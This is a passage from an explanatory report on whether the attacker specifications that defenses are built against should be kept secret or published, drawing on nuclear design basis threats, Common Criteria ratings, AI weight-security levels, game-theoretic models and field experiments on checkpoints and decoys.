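# Secret and Published Specifications of the Attacker a Defense Must Withstand

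## What an adversary specification contains and who needs to read it

An adversary specification is a written description of the attacker that a defense must withstand. It usually lists the attackers' number, skills, tools and time, and any help they have from inside. Governments write these specifications for nuclear plants, where they are usually called design basis threats (DBTs). Testing laboratories use them to rate smart cards and other security products under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The research organization RAND has written a set for companies that develop advanced AI. A thief could copy these companies' model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work.

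Builders need an adversary specification to build the defense, and outsiders need it to judge the result. Because an attacker could read it too, some owners keep all or part of their specifications secret. Others publish theirs in full. Which practice is safer depends partly on what a specification contains and who can do their work without seeing it.

### Capabilities in place of probabilities

An engineer who protects a plant against floods can estimate how often the river will reach a given height and build the wall to match, because the estimate doesn't affect the river. A human attacker, however, may learn of an estimate and act on it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses small worked examples to show how this can undermine the estimate. Suppose a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and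 the attacker knows the ranking. He skips the top two, since the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, since they may be too unlikely to succeed, and carries out the middle one. The attacks the experts ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. An attacker who instead tries whatever the defender rates most likely to succeed would make any ranking come true, even one drawn at random.

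Keeping the estimate secret does not fully fix it. In another of their examples, an attacker must choose between two port cities. Both sides initially believe that an attack has a 30 percent chance of success at port A and a 60 percent chance at port B, and that a successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. Given these beliefs, the attacker chooses B, so the defender should spend the money there. But if the attacker can scout B beforehand and learn whether an attack would work, he will turn to A in the 40 percent of cases where it would not. Protecting B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the money saves 576,000. The defender's experts made no mistake in their estimate, but the attacker had learned more by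 the day of the attack.

A National Research Council committee advising on the protection of US nuclear weapons reached a similar practical conclusion in *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011). It advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design that protection, because there was no comprehensive analytical basis for defining an adversary's strategies or their chances of success. It recommended that designers consider a plausible range of adversary capabilities.

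Someone still has to judge which attackers are credible enough to include in the specification. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide for governments, sets out a procedure for doing this. Authorities may exclude adversaries who lack the means or the motive, but they should record why, and they should hesitate to exclude a highly capable group merely because it seems to have no motive. Builders can then design defenses against the adversaries that remain, and inspectors can test those defenses against the same specification.

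The defended level is the strongest attacker that the specification requires the defense to stop. For example, a warehouse owner might order a building that will keep out four people with power tools for ten minutes, which is how long the police take to arrive. The defended level is then four people attacking with power tools for ten minutes. The builder has not promised that the building will withstand a fifth person, dynamite or a longer attack. It may well hold against five people if the builder left a margin, but the owner cannot count on it.

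In nuclear security, the IAEA tells each state to set a threshold of attacker capability. The operator is responsible for defending against attackers below it, and the state takes the main responsibility for those above. Capability can rarely be expressed as a single number, because eight people with hand tools may be weaker than two with explosives. The IAEA guide advises authors to describe a combination of traits that could occur in one real group, rather than simply adding together the worst traits of different adversaries.

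### Five layers

A specification and its supporting record contain five layers of information, and their owner can publish or withhold each one separately. For the warehouse they might be:

- the class of attacker: organized burglars with no accomplice on the staff;
- the numerical capabilities: four people and ten minutes;
- the attack methods: cutting through a door, wall or roof with power tools;
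- the reasons for choosing that level: local burglary records, the police response time, the price of thicker walls;
- the results of tests against it: a hired crew needed twelve minutes to get through the roof.

Real documents are longer. The IAEA lists twenty attributes for authorities to consider, among them persistence, willingness to die, explosives, transport, funding, planning skill and local sympathizers. It also publishes a model DBT as a blank form, with columns for armed and unarmed attackers. The space for the size of the group contains only the words "Insert a number." The public can therefore see which questions a government should answer, but not its answers. The National Research Council published the recommendations from its own report but withheld the findings as too sensitive, so the public could read only part of the basis for the recommendations.

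The table shows what three fields publish and what they keep secret. Attack potential is the Common Criteria score for the effort an attack needs. OC1 to OC5 are RAND's "operational capacity" classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Layer | US nuclear plants | Common Criteria products | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
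| Class of attacker | Public in general terms | Public, as grades of attack potential | Public, as OC1 to OC5 |
| Numerical capabilities | Secret | Public, as points for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment | Public, as rough budgets and team sizes |
| Attack methods | Modes of attack public, weapons secret | Mostly public, some detailed catalogues restricted | Public, as a list of attack routes |
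| Reasons for the level | Procedure public, intelligence secret | Public | Public for RAND's levels; varies by developer |
| Test results | Summaries public, site details secret | Certificate and summary public, full report restricted | Mostly secret |

The specification in the nuclear column is the most sharply divided between public and secret parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the US regulation for civilian plants, describes attackers who may come in several groups and may be willing to die. Their weapons and ammunition appear only in non-public guidance, the adversary characteristics documents (ACDs).

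### The specification and the defense

The five layers are separate from the defense itself, which includes guard positions, patrol times, passwords and keys. An owner can keep all of these secret while publishing the defended level. Cryptographers routinely publish a cipher and an estimate of the computing effort needed to break it, and keep only the key secret. Conversely, a government may withhold the number of attackers its guards must stop even though the guard towers are visible from the road.

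The IAEA wants people drafting a design basis threat (DBT) to ignore a site's existing protection when they decide which adversaries could succeed, because an operator might later remove a measure that the DBT gives no reason to keep.

An attacker who knows the defended level still learns how much force would exceed it, which he could not learn from a floor plan. A burglar who reads that the warehouse is defended against four people learns to bring a fifth, though not which wall to cut. How much this helps him depends on how hard it is to exceed the level. Adding one more burglar is easy, but a modern cipher's published level is so far beyond any existing computer that knowing it doesn't help an attacker. A patient observer can also infer part of a secret level from visible defenses by counting guards and measuring walls. The National Research Council advised weapons sites to track the information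 available to an adversary and use it to work out how an attack might come.

### Who needs which layer

Designers and operators have the strongest need for the numbers and methods, because they cannot choose the thickness of a wall without some idea of the tools it must resist. The IAEA describes a performance-based approach, in which the regulator gives operators the DBT and they design to it. But it also describes a prescriptive approach, in which the regulator keeps the threat information to itself and orders particular measures, so an operator can put up a compliant fence without learning whom it should stop. The IAEA favors a DBT where an attack could do the most harm, because operators can then fit the protection to the site and the state can be surer that it suffices. Inspectors need every layer, because without the numbers they cannot stage a fair mock attack, and without earlier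 results they cannot tell whether the operator has repaired a fault.

Legislators need the reasons for the chosen level and the overall test results more than details such as the type of ammunition. According to the National Research Council, how much risk to accept is a decision for government and rests on nontechnical considerations. In 2005 the US Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider twelve factors when it revised the DBT, including suicide attacks and large coordinated teams, but did not set the number of attackers. The Congressional Research Service's public briefing for legislators, *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, lists the DBT's headings (number, training, weapons, tactics) but states that the specifics are classified. Courts also need the reasons, and sometimes the numbers, to decide whether an agency has acted lawfully.

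People who live near a plant want to know whether the level covers the attacks they fear and whether the guards pass their tests. They also use information that has little to do with guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has noted that documents on how a reactor is built and operated let the public assess its safety, which makes them hard to withhold. A customer choosing between two smart cards wants to compare the class of attacker and the test result for each. An insurer needs the level and the test record to price the risk of a break-in. Researchers need the methods and the reasons because outsiders can catch mistakes in them, such as an outdated assumption about cutting tools.

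Some of these readers can make do with cleared review, in which outsiders see secret material but may not publish it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds closed discussions with people who have clearance, and in July 2026 it released a record titled *Closed Meeting with Cleared Stakeholders to Discuss the Design-Basis Threat* (2026). Such access can help a legislator or a judge, but it does little for a customer or a neighbor who must take the reviewer's word.

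### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Advocates of secrecy argue that attackers who know what a defense can withstand will prepare just enough to exceed it. A gang that knows a warehouse's defenses can stop four people will recruit only a fifth. A gang that has to guess may bring too few people and fail, or recruit more than it needs, which takes more money and raises the chance that someone talks. On this view, secrecy makes every attack harder to plan and places little burden on the defender. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds the number of attackers, the size of vehicle bombs and the exact weapons for "operational security" reasons, and the IAEA advises states to protect any attacker specification (a design basis threat, or DBT) that operators use in designing security.

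The argument is plausible, but it applies only where the attacker can add strength cheaply, the defense has little margin above its stated level, and that level is hard to work out by watching the site. The examples from Brown and Cox show that an attacker's choice can depend on the defender's analysis, but they do not measure how often real attackers behave that way. In another case from the same article, better information makes attackers less dangerous. An attacker who can scout both ports learns 28 percent of the time that neither attack would work, and so has no reason to try.

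Advocates of publication answer that an agency setting the level in secret may set it at what the defenders can afford, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is too low. The watchdog group POGO (2006) made this charge in a letter to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, arguing that the agency based the DBT on what a private guard force could handle and not on the actual threat. Replying to similar comments in 2007, the Commission wrote that the rule describes the largest adversary it could reasonably expect private guards to stop, that it had also drawn on intelligence assessments, and that cost had not set the level. Both sides therefore accept that the guards' capacity affects the level, but they disagree about whether the level falls short of the threat.

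Outsiders can criticize the parts of a specification that are public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed more flexible security rules, with estimated net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, attacked the plan the day it was unveiled. Its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that plants could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police. If the Commission had instead cut the secret number of attackers, the group would have had no text to criticize. The Commission can revise the adversary characteristics documents (ACDs) without amending the regulation, provided the changes stay within its scope, and some commenters on the 2005 proposal for the rule called this secret rulemaking. The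 Commission answered that the public rule contains every legal requirement and enough detail for meaningful comment. It also submits the design basis threat (DBT) to law enforcement and intelligence agencies for review, so some people outside the Commission do examine it.

The evidence on these claims is indirect, because no trial has directly compared a secret with a published specification for the same facility. Such a trial would be hard to run. Attacks on guarded sites are rare (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found only a few to study when it set its attacker numbers), and a published number can't be made secret again. Researchers have instead used formal models to work out what an attacker would do with the knowledge, and experiments and field data to study how people behave once they know a limit. Regulators' files, audits, mock attacks and court cases record what has happened under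 secret specifications. Experience with published ones comes from the Common Criteria and the AI security levels, and a few fields keep both a public and a secret specification of the same threat.

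## What formal models say about revealing the defended level

Cryptographers settled a similar question in favor of publication more than a century ago. Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over the telegraph. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need to be secret, so that no harm is done if the enemy captures it. Another, as *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* gives it in English, is that the correspondents can change the key whenever they like. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later assumed that "the enemy knows the system."

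The principle depends on a key that is easy to change. An army that loses a cipher machine picks a new key and keeps using the same type of machine. Each binary digit added to a key also doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. The designer can therefore publish everything else. Publication also lets outside mathematicians look for flaws before an enemy finds them. However, the designers of the Data Encryption Standard, a US cipher of the 1970s, published the algorithm but kept their reasons for the design secret.

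A guard force has a few things that work like keys, such as radio codes and patrol times, which it can change every day, but it can't change its strength that quickly. If the number of attackers it can stop leaks out, the operator has to hire and train more guards or build thicker walls, which can take months or years. Kerckhoffs's reasoning implies both that a defense should not depend on a secret so hard to replace, since it may leak, and that the operator has good reason to protect the secret until it does.

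Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, questions the principle even for computers. He points out that cryptographers no longer assume an attacker has unlimited computing power, but still assume he has unlimited ingenuity and will find any attack that exists. Real attackers have to discover an attack first, and a defender who watches them in the meantime can learn how they work. Shannon's maxim is good advice for a designer but a poor guide to how much a particular enemy knows. How much an attacker gains by learning the defended level depends on what he would otherwise have believed and what force costs him.

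### An attacker who pays for his force

Suppose an attacker gains 100 if he succeeds and pays 6 for each unit of force he brings, win or lose. He succeeds only if his force exceeds the defended level, and he attacks only if he expects a profit.

If the owner publishes a level of 11, the attacker sends 12 units at a cost of 72 and takes a target worth 100, for a net gain of 28. Suppose instead that the owner keeps the level secret and the attacker thinks every level from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each extra unit then raises his chance of success by at most one in twenty, which is worth at most 5 to him, but costs 6. He therefore does not attack, although 12 units would have won.

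A stronger site, by contrast, benefits from publishing its level. Beating a published level of 17 would take 18 units and cost 108, which is more than the prize, so the attacker leaves the site alone. If the level is secret and he wrongly believes it lies somewhere from 1 to 12, each extra unit up to 13 is worth more than 8 to him and costs only 6. He sends 13 units, certain he will win, and loses the 78 he spent on them. The owner stops the attack but has to fight it, and guards may die.

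| Actual level | What the attacker believes | Force he sends | His profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11, because the owner published it | 12 | 28 | Attack succeeds |
| 11 | Anything from 1 to 20 | 0 | 0 | No attack |
| 17 | 17, because the owner published it | 0 | 0 | No attack |
| 17 | Anything from 1 to 12 | 13 | −78 | Attack fails |

Keeping the defended level secret can therefore protect a weak defense, and publishing it lets a strong defense deter attackers. With these numbers, a defense is strong enough to deter them at level 16 or above, because beating level 16 takes 17 units and costs 102.

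The price of force matters as much as the level. At 4 per unit, an attacker who believes the level is anywhere from 1 to 20 would bring 21 units, at a total cost of 84, and beat every possible level. At 9 per unit, he would not attack the site at level 11 even if its level were published. For that site, secrecy makes a difference only at prices between about 4.8 and 8.3 per unit, where the attacker can profitably beat the actual level but not every level he considers possible. An attacker who can add ten men very cheaply does not need to know the level, which limits the argument by advocates of secrecy that an attacker can easily add one more man.

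The secret level of 11 is safe only because the attacker thinks the level might be 16 or more. If he learned that owners never build above 12, he would send 13 units and win. He has some reason to suspect this, because an owner whom secrecy already protects at 11 gains no extra deterrence by paying for 17. An owner who publishes has to reach 16 to deter anyone, but does deter attackers once he reaches it. Attackers can also read POGO's charge that the secret nuclear level is too low, which may lower their estimate whether or not the charge is true.

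### What an attacker can infer from silence

The same attacker behaves differently when only some owners publish. Suppose there are twenty sites, one at each level from 1 to 20, and he cannot tell them apart. If no owner publishes, he attacks none of them. If the owners of the sites at levels 17 to 20 publish, the remaining sites run from level 1 to 16. A force that could beat any of these would cost 102, so he still does not attack. If the owner of the level 16 site also publishes, the attacker knows that 16 units will beat any of the fifteen remaining sites. That force costs 96, so he can attack any one of them at a profit of 4.

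Economists call this kind of process unraveling. In its full form, it reveals every site's level. For example, an insurer who cannot see the levels might charge every silent site the premium for an average one. Sites above the average then publish to get a lower premium. This lowers the average of the remaining sites, so the best of those publish in turn. Eventually only the weakest site stays silent, because it has nothing to gain by publishing, and everyone can infer its level from its silence.

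Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, modeled the first step of this process for computer systems. Attackers who want money prefer less protected targets, other things being equal, so the owner of a well-protected system can deter them by showing how well protected it is. Those attackers may then target someone else's system.

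Several things can stop the unraveling, and a uniform legal rule of secrecy stops it most completely. US nuclear operators are forbidden to publish the numbers they defend against, so nobody can conclude from one plant's silence that it is weak. The rule protects the industry less well than it protects individual plants, because an attacker may still suspect that the regulator chose secrecy to hide a weakness common to all of them.

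Owners may also face several audiences with different interests. The owner of the site at level 15 would like the insurer to know that level, but if the owner published it, the attacker would know to bring 16 units. The owner may therefore stay silent, so the insurer can no longer treat silence as proof of weakness. Telling the insurer privately would solve the problem if the insurer could keep the secret.

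Finally, a published level deters only if attackers believe it. A site at level 5 can claim to be at level 17 as easily as a site that really is. The stronger site could hire independent testers to prove its claim, but tests cost money, and a convincing report might have to describe the defenses. If proof is too expensive, strong sites stay silent along with the weak ones.

### Hidden patrols and allocations

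In much of the formal work on secrecy, the attacker knows roughly how strong the defender is but not where the guards are. These models apply more directly to patrol schedules and sensor positions than to an adversary specification, but two of their results apply to both.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding to compare announcing where the police are with keeping their positions secret. A driver weighs what he gains by speeding against the fine he expects to pay. Suppose ten police cars each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains $5 for every mile he speeds. If the fine is $100 and he does not know where the police are, he expects to pay $10 a mile, so he obeys the limit on the whole road. If the police announced their positions, he would obey only on the ten watched miles. If the fine is $30, he expects to pay only $3 a mile when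 the police are hidden, so he speeds everywhere. Announcing their positions would make him obey on the ten watched miles, where the $30 fine exceeds his $5 gain. Secrecy therefore works better when the expected fine per mile exceeds the gain from speeding. When only the full fine exceeds that gain, the police do better to announce their positions. Experiments on predictable enforcement have examined whether people respond this way.

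Lazear applied the same reasoning to school tests. Students who find learning hard may give up if the test could cover anything, so the school should announce exactly what it will ask. More able students will study the whole subject if the requirements are vague. A site operator resembles a student in that it may prepare only for the specified attacker. Keeping the specification secret from the public does not prevent this, because nuclear operators receive it anyway. To prevent it, the regulator would have to keep the specification vague for operators too.

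*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models an attacker who strikes one of two targets and a defender who divides a security budget between them. The attacker multiplies the value he places on each target by the chance that an attack there would succeed, and strikes the target with the larger product. If he values the targets at 10 and 6, and an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 at the first and 0.6 at the second, he compares 3 with 3.6 and strikes the second. The attacker can see the defenses, but the defender does not know how much the attacker values each target.

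Bier concluded that the defender should announce the allocation. If the defender keeps it secret, a rational attacker will work out what a sensible defender would have done and respond to that. Announcing the same allocation would bring the same response, so she does at least as well by making it public. Moving first and publicly also lets her choose a different allocation that steers him toward a target she minds losing less. If the attacker also loses something by attacking, a public defense may deter him altogether. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson also preferred a public allocation in their 2007 version, published in an economics journal under the same title, *Choosing What to Protect*.

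The argument assumes that the attacker can work out the hidden choice, which requires knowing the defender's budget and priorities. Bier listed other limits. A defender who has spent the money badly, guarding low-value targets and leaving valuable ones open, may do better to hide this. An air marshal cannot be split between flights, so if there are too few for every plane, announcing which flights have one would lead attackers to choose a flight without one. Hackers may not know which machine holds the valuable data, and visible protection would show them. Some attackers enjoy beating a hard target, so strong defenses may attract them.

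Randomization removes much of the difficulty with the air marshals. In a Stackelberg model, a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it and responds. The policy can be a set of probabilities, such as a two-in-three chance that guards will cover a terminal on any given day. The attacker may know the probabilities, but not what the guards will do today. Software used at Los Angeles International Airport is based on such a model. The arrangement resembles Kerckhoffs's cipher in that the policy is public and the defender keeps a small secret, the guards' schedule, which changes each day.

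If part of that daily secret leaks, the damage depends on how much else the attacker can infer from it. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if it is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. If he strikes target 3 or 4, she gains 2 if it is guarded and loses 1 if it is not. Without a leak, her best policy is to guard targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one third of the time each, which gives her an average result of zero wherever he strikes.

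Now the attacker learns each day whether target 1 has a guard. If the defender always guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, he can work out where both guards are, and her average result falls to −4/3. If she uses all six possible pairs of targets, with suitable probabilities, it falls only to −8/9. Her best response to the leak is to guard target 1 every day and vary the position of the other guard, which gives −1/3. The attacker then learns nothing from watching target 1, because he already knows it will be guarded.

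The same concern applies when an owner wants to publish some layers of a specification and withhold others. Publishing the required wall thickness may also reveal the size of the explosive charge that the wall must resist. The class of attacker is safer to publish, as long as many different numbers fit it.

Kouam and Rass (2026) modeled a hacker who is already inside a network and moving toward a critical machine in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*. The defender places a limited number of detectors on the possible routes and returns at random intervals. They compared cases in which the hacker sees where the detectors are, has a probabilistic belief about where they are, or knows nothing and treats all placements as equally likely. Using maps of possible attacks on one computer network and two industrial robots, they found that limiting the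 hacker's reconnaissance helps the defender, and that a defender who cannot hide everything can recover part of the loss by shaping what the hacker believes.

Two of Kouam and Rass's assumptions favor secrecy. They wanted clear instructions that a network manager could carry out, so their defender chooses one fixed placement instead of randomizing, and a fixed placement is much less effective once exposed. The hacker who knows nothing also doesn't try to work out where a sensible defender would put the detectors, whereas Bier's attacker would.

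### Hidden strength

A secret defended level resembles the situation in a different group of models, where the defender knows something about her own strength or weakness that the attacker cannot deduce. Bier's argument for announcing does not settle whether she should reveal the level in this case, because doing so would give the attacker information he could not have worked out.

Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) models a defender who knows how vulnerable each site is and an attacker who sees only how much the defender spends there. Extra guards at a weak site reduce the expected damage from an attack on it, but they may also reveal that it is weak and so make an attack more likely. Powell found that if an additional dollar buys no more protection at a vulnerable site than at a sound one, the defender generally spends as though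 she did not know which site was vulnerable, so her spending reveals nothing. If it buys more at the vulnerable site, the added protection may outweigh the higher chance of attack.

A regulator who applies one specification to every power reactor gets part of this benefit, because nobody can identify the most fragile plant by finding the one with the highest required level. The benefit would survive publication of the common number, but it could be lost if the regulator published a separate number for each plant.

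*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) lets the defender choose what to tell the attacker. In each period she spends on either short-term measures such as police patrols or lasting ones such as barriers, then tells the truth about this spending, says nothing or lies. The attacker does not know which of two types of defender he faces. The types may differ in characteristics such as the value of the target or the effectiveness of the defenses. He revises his estimate of her type after her statement, and again after the result of any attack. An attack succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the strength of the defense, so a defense of 1 stops half of all attacks and a defense of 3 stops three quarters.

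Earlier work by Zhuang and Bier suggests that the defender should always tell the truth if the attacker knows the defender's type and honesty costs least. The 2010 simulations show that when the type is hidden, some defenders strictly prefer secrecy or deception, even though it costs more, because they can pass for a type that interests the attacker less. Where the attacker can see last period's spending at the start of the next, secrecy or deception works for one period at most. An operator whose guards and walls are visible from outside faces a similar limit.

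*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) presents the model closest to a secret defended level. A police station has either one patrol unit or two, with equal probability, and the attacker does not know which. He attacks one of three districts. If the district is unguarded, the police lose 12 for A or B and 2 for C, and the attacker gains the same amount. If it is guarded, neither side gains or loses anything.

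Suppose the station reveals its strength and the attacker also knows how often it covers each district. With one unit, it covers A and B half the time each and loses 6 on average. With two units, it covers A and B seven eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, and loses 1.5. Now suppose the stronger station puts its second unit in plain clothes. The attacker sees one unit either way. He still prefers A or B, where he expects to gain 3, to C, where he would gain 2. The weaker station loses 6 as before. The stronger one has a unit in A and another in B, so it catches him every time and loses nothing.

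A small change in the payoffs reverses the result. If the police gain 8 by catching an attacker in C, the stronger station does better with openness than with secrecy. Its announced coverage leaves the attacker indifferent between the districts. Under the usual assumption that an indifferent attacker makes the choice the defender prefers, he goes to C, and the station gains 0.5 on average. In simulations with twenty targets, Guo and colleagues found that secrecy did better on average only when the two sides' interests were almost exactly opposed. Openness did better when the defender had more opportunity to steer the attacker toward a target that he liked and that the defender could lose without much harm.

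Secrecy helps the strong station here, whereas it hurt the strong site in the example with the force of 17. Much of the difference arises because the attacker in the police example has to strike somewhere, so the strong station may catch him but cannot deter him. If every attack reduced his payoff by 2, announcing both units would deter him, and the strong station would also lose nothing under disclosure. If every attack reduced his payoff by 3.5, he would not attack whenever he saw a single unit, since his expected gain before that reduction would be only 3. Secrecy would then protect the weak station, as it protected the site at level 11.

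Guo and colleagues also assumed that a station can hide a patrol unit but cannot display one it does not have, which makes what it reveals believable. If the attacker sees a number of units he did not expect, he assumes that the station has no others in reserve. This is close to the reasoning behind unraveling, in which people assume that the defender lacks anything she has not shown.

None of these game models lets the attacker learn the defended level and then bring just enough force to exceed it, which is what advocates of secrecy fear most. The attackers in Bier's model and in the police example choose where to strike. The attacker in the model of Zhuang and colleagues has a force of fixed size and chooses whether to strike. The models show when a defender with private information can gain by hiding it. They do not show how much the number in a particular specification would help an attacker,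 because that depends on how hard it is for him to bring more force and on what he already believes.

### Attackers who come back

A secret also loses value as attackers learn from trying. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) uses the variable *L* for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because its variables take the values high and low rather than numbers. Swire began with two clichés that cannot both be generally true. His announcement of the article, *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasts the computer expert's belief that there is no security through obscurity with the military warning that loose lips sink ships. He attributed the conflict to differences in the situations the two groups have in mind.

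*L* is high for software. A hacker can buy a copy of a program and attack it thousands of times at home, learning something from each failure that he can pass on to others. Hiding the program's design delays him only briefly, while publishing it may attract people who will repair it. *L* is much lower for a guarded nuclear site. Few groups ever attack one, the survivors of a failed attack are likely to be in prison, and they learn only that their force was too small, not by how much. A secret defended level could therefore stay useful there for years. Smart cards are closer to software, since an attacker can buy a hundred and destroy ninety-nine while learning how to open the last.

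*L* can also rise without any attack, because former guards talk and contractors see drawings. An owner who depends on a secret level therefore needs a way to estimate how much of it has already leaked.

In a reply that Farber (2004) forwarded to a mailing list in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, David Byrden objected that the argument treated disclosure as all or nothing. He wrote that supporters of disclosure do not want to publish every last detail. This matters for an adversary specification because *L* can differ between its layers. An attacker who attacks a plant learns little about how many attackers it must stop. He can learn the thickness of a fence by looking at it, so the owner gains little by keeping that secret. He could hardly discover the reasons for the chosen level by attacking, but they help him only if he can work back from them to the number of attackers.

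## Experiments and field data on attackers who know the limits

Attackers in the formal models always choose the best response to what they know. Real people learn slowly, misread warnings and sometimes ignore what they know. Researchers can't stage raids on guarded sites to watch how attackers prepare, so they have studied hired hackers in a laboratory, drunk drivers, fish sellers, polluters and car thieves.

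The people in these studies knew about different kinds of limit. A threshold is the point at which a rule begins to apply, such as the size of a cash deposit that a bank must report, and a person who knows it can stay below it. A person who knows an inspection schedule can wait or go elsewhere. An attacker who knows a defended level still has to gather enough force to exceed it. Most of the evidence concerns thresholds and schedules.

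### Hackers warned about decoys

The Tularosa study tested whether a defense still works when attackers know it may be there. Its subjects were 139 professional penetration testers, whom organizations hire to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated company network, which had 50 real machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but resisted every attack. Some testers read a warning that "there may be deception on the network." The researchers randomly assigned testers to the four combinations of decoys or no decoys and warning or no warning.

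Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed results for 123 of the testers, leaving out 16, most because of faulty data collection or a late start. Their measures included how often testers tried EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, against real machines, and how many successful break-ins testers reported.

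| Group | Testers | EternalBlue attempts on real machines (average) | Successes reported (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

The testers who faced decoys and had read the warning made the least progress. They aimed Metasploit, the most popular attack tool in the study, at an average of 3.42 decoys, compared with 1.7 for testers who faced decoys without a warning. They also touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because they went looking for the deception. One wrote that the warning "really screwed with my head." That tester was the only one to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for decoys.

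On one measure, the warning may have helped the attackers. Of the 30 warned testers, 11 tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who had no warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think this is because the warned testers had made less progress. But the warning may instead have made them more careful about which machines to trust.

The warning had no statistically significant effect on testers who faced no decoys, although some of them blamed imaginary decoys for their failures. An owner therefore can't count on a false warning to replace a real defense.

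Some of the reported differences may be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons and left out the nonsignificant ones for lack of space. A few printed figures are also inconsistent. The test statistic for EternalBlue attempts across the four groups corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the article gives 0.014. It also gives 1.4 as the average number of successes for all testers who faced decoys, which is lower than the average for either group it combines. The setting was also artificial, since the testers had one day and no fear of arrest, while more than half said that their usual jobs last a week or longer.

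The warning described the kind of defense testers might meet, but not its location or amount. It resembles a specification that gives the class of attacker but not the numbers. More precise information may have a different effect. In an earlier pilot study, participants who were told specifically to expect decoys began more slowly, whereas the vaguer warning in the main study made testers rush.

### Checkpoints and inspections that people learned to avoid

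*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011, in which police set up checkpoints for drunk drivers and drivers had to work out the schedule for themselves. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in their areas to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then assigned 75 police stations to check only the best place and 72 to rotate among all three on random days, while 76 carried on as before. Drivers had little experience of such checks. Surveyors who spent 925 nights in the areas of the 76 comparison stations saw only seven checkpoints.

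Night accidents fell by 35 percent where the checkpoints rotated, measured over the campaign and the 90 days after it. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, and the difference between the two was significant. Night deaths fell by 36 percent with rotation, but that estimate is less certain and does not differ significantly from the one for fixed checkpoints. The article's abstract reports smaller falls of 17 and 25 percent for rotation, but in the text these are the averages for all stations that held checkpoints.

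The number of drunk drivers caught helps to explain the difference. At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer per night when they checked more often, and fewer as the weeks passed. At rotating checkpoints, the number stayed roughly steady. Drivers near a fixed checkpoint had apparently learned to take another road.

They did not all do so. At the end of the campaign, the researchers asked every station to hold one checkpoint at its second-best location. Stations with rotating checkpoints caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers there than the comparison stations did. Stations with fixed checkpoints also caught about 32 percent fewer, even though they had never checked that road before. This second estimate is imprecise. Some drivers who met the police on one road may have expected to meet them on the next.

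Banerjee and colleagues then used a model of how drivers learn to simulate other campaigns. The best campaign without an announcement cut drunk driving by 67 percent. Announcing that a campaign had begun, without giving the locations, raised the reduction to 72 percent. The researchers had considered testing announcements in the trial, but could not be sure that every driver would hear them in time. The simulation suggests that police could gain by announcing the checks while keeping the locations secret. In Lazear's model, too, hidden positions work well when the expected penalty is high enough, but his drivers already know how many police cars are out.

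Fish sellers in Chile also learned when to expect inspectors. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduces. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between street markets on set days. Government inspectors visited 39 circuits on a regular schedule and 44 on varying days, and did not visit another 23. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers sent people posing as customers to ask for hake on about 900 visits to stalls.

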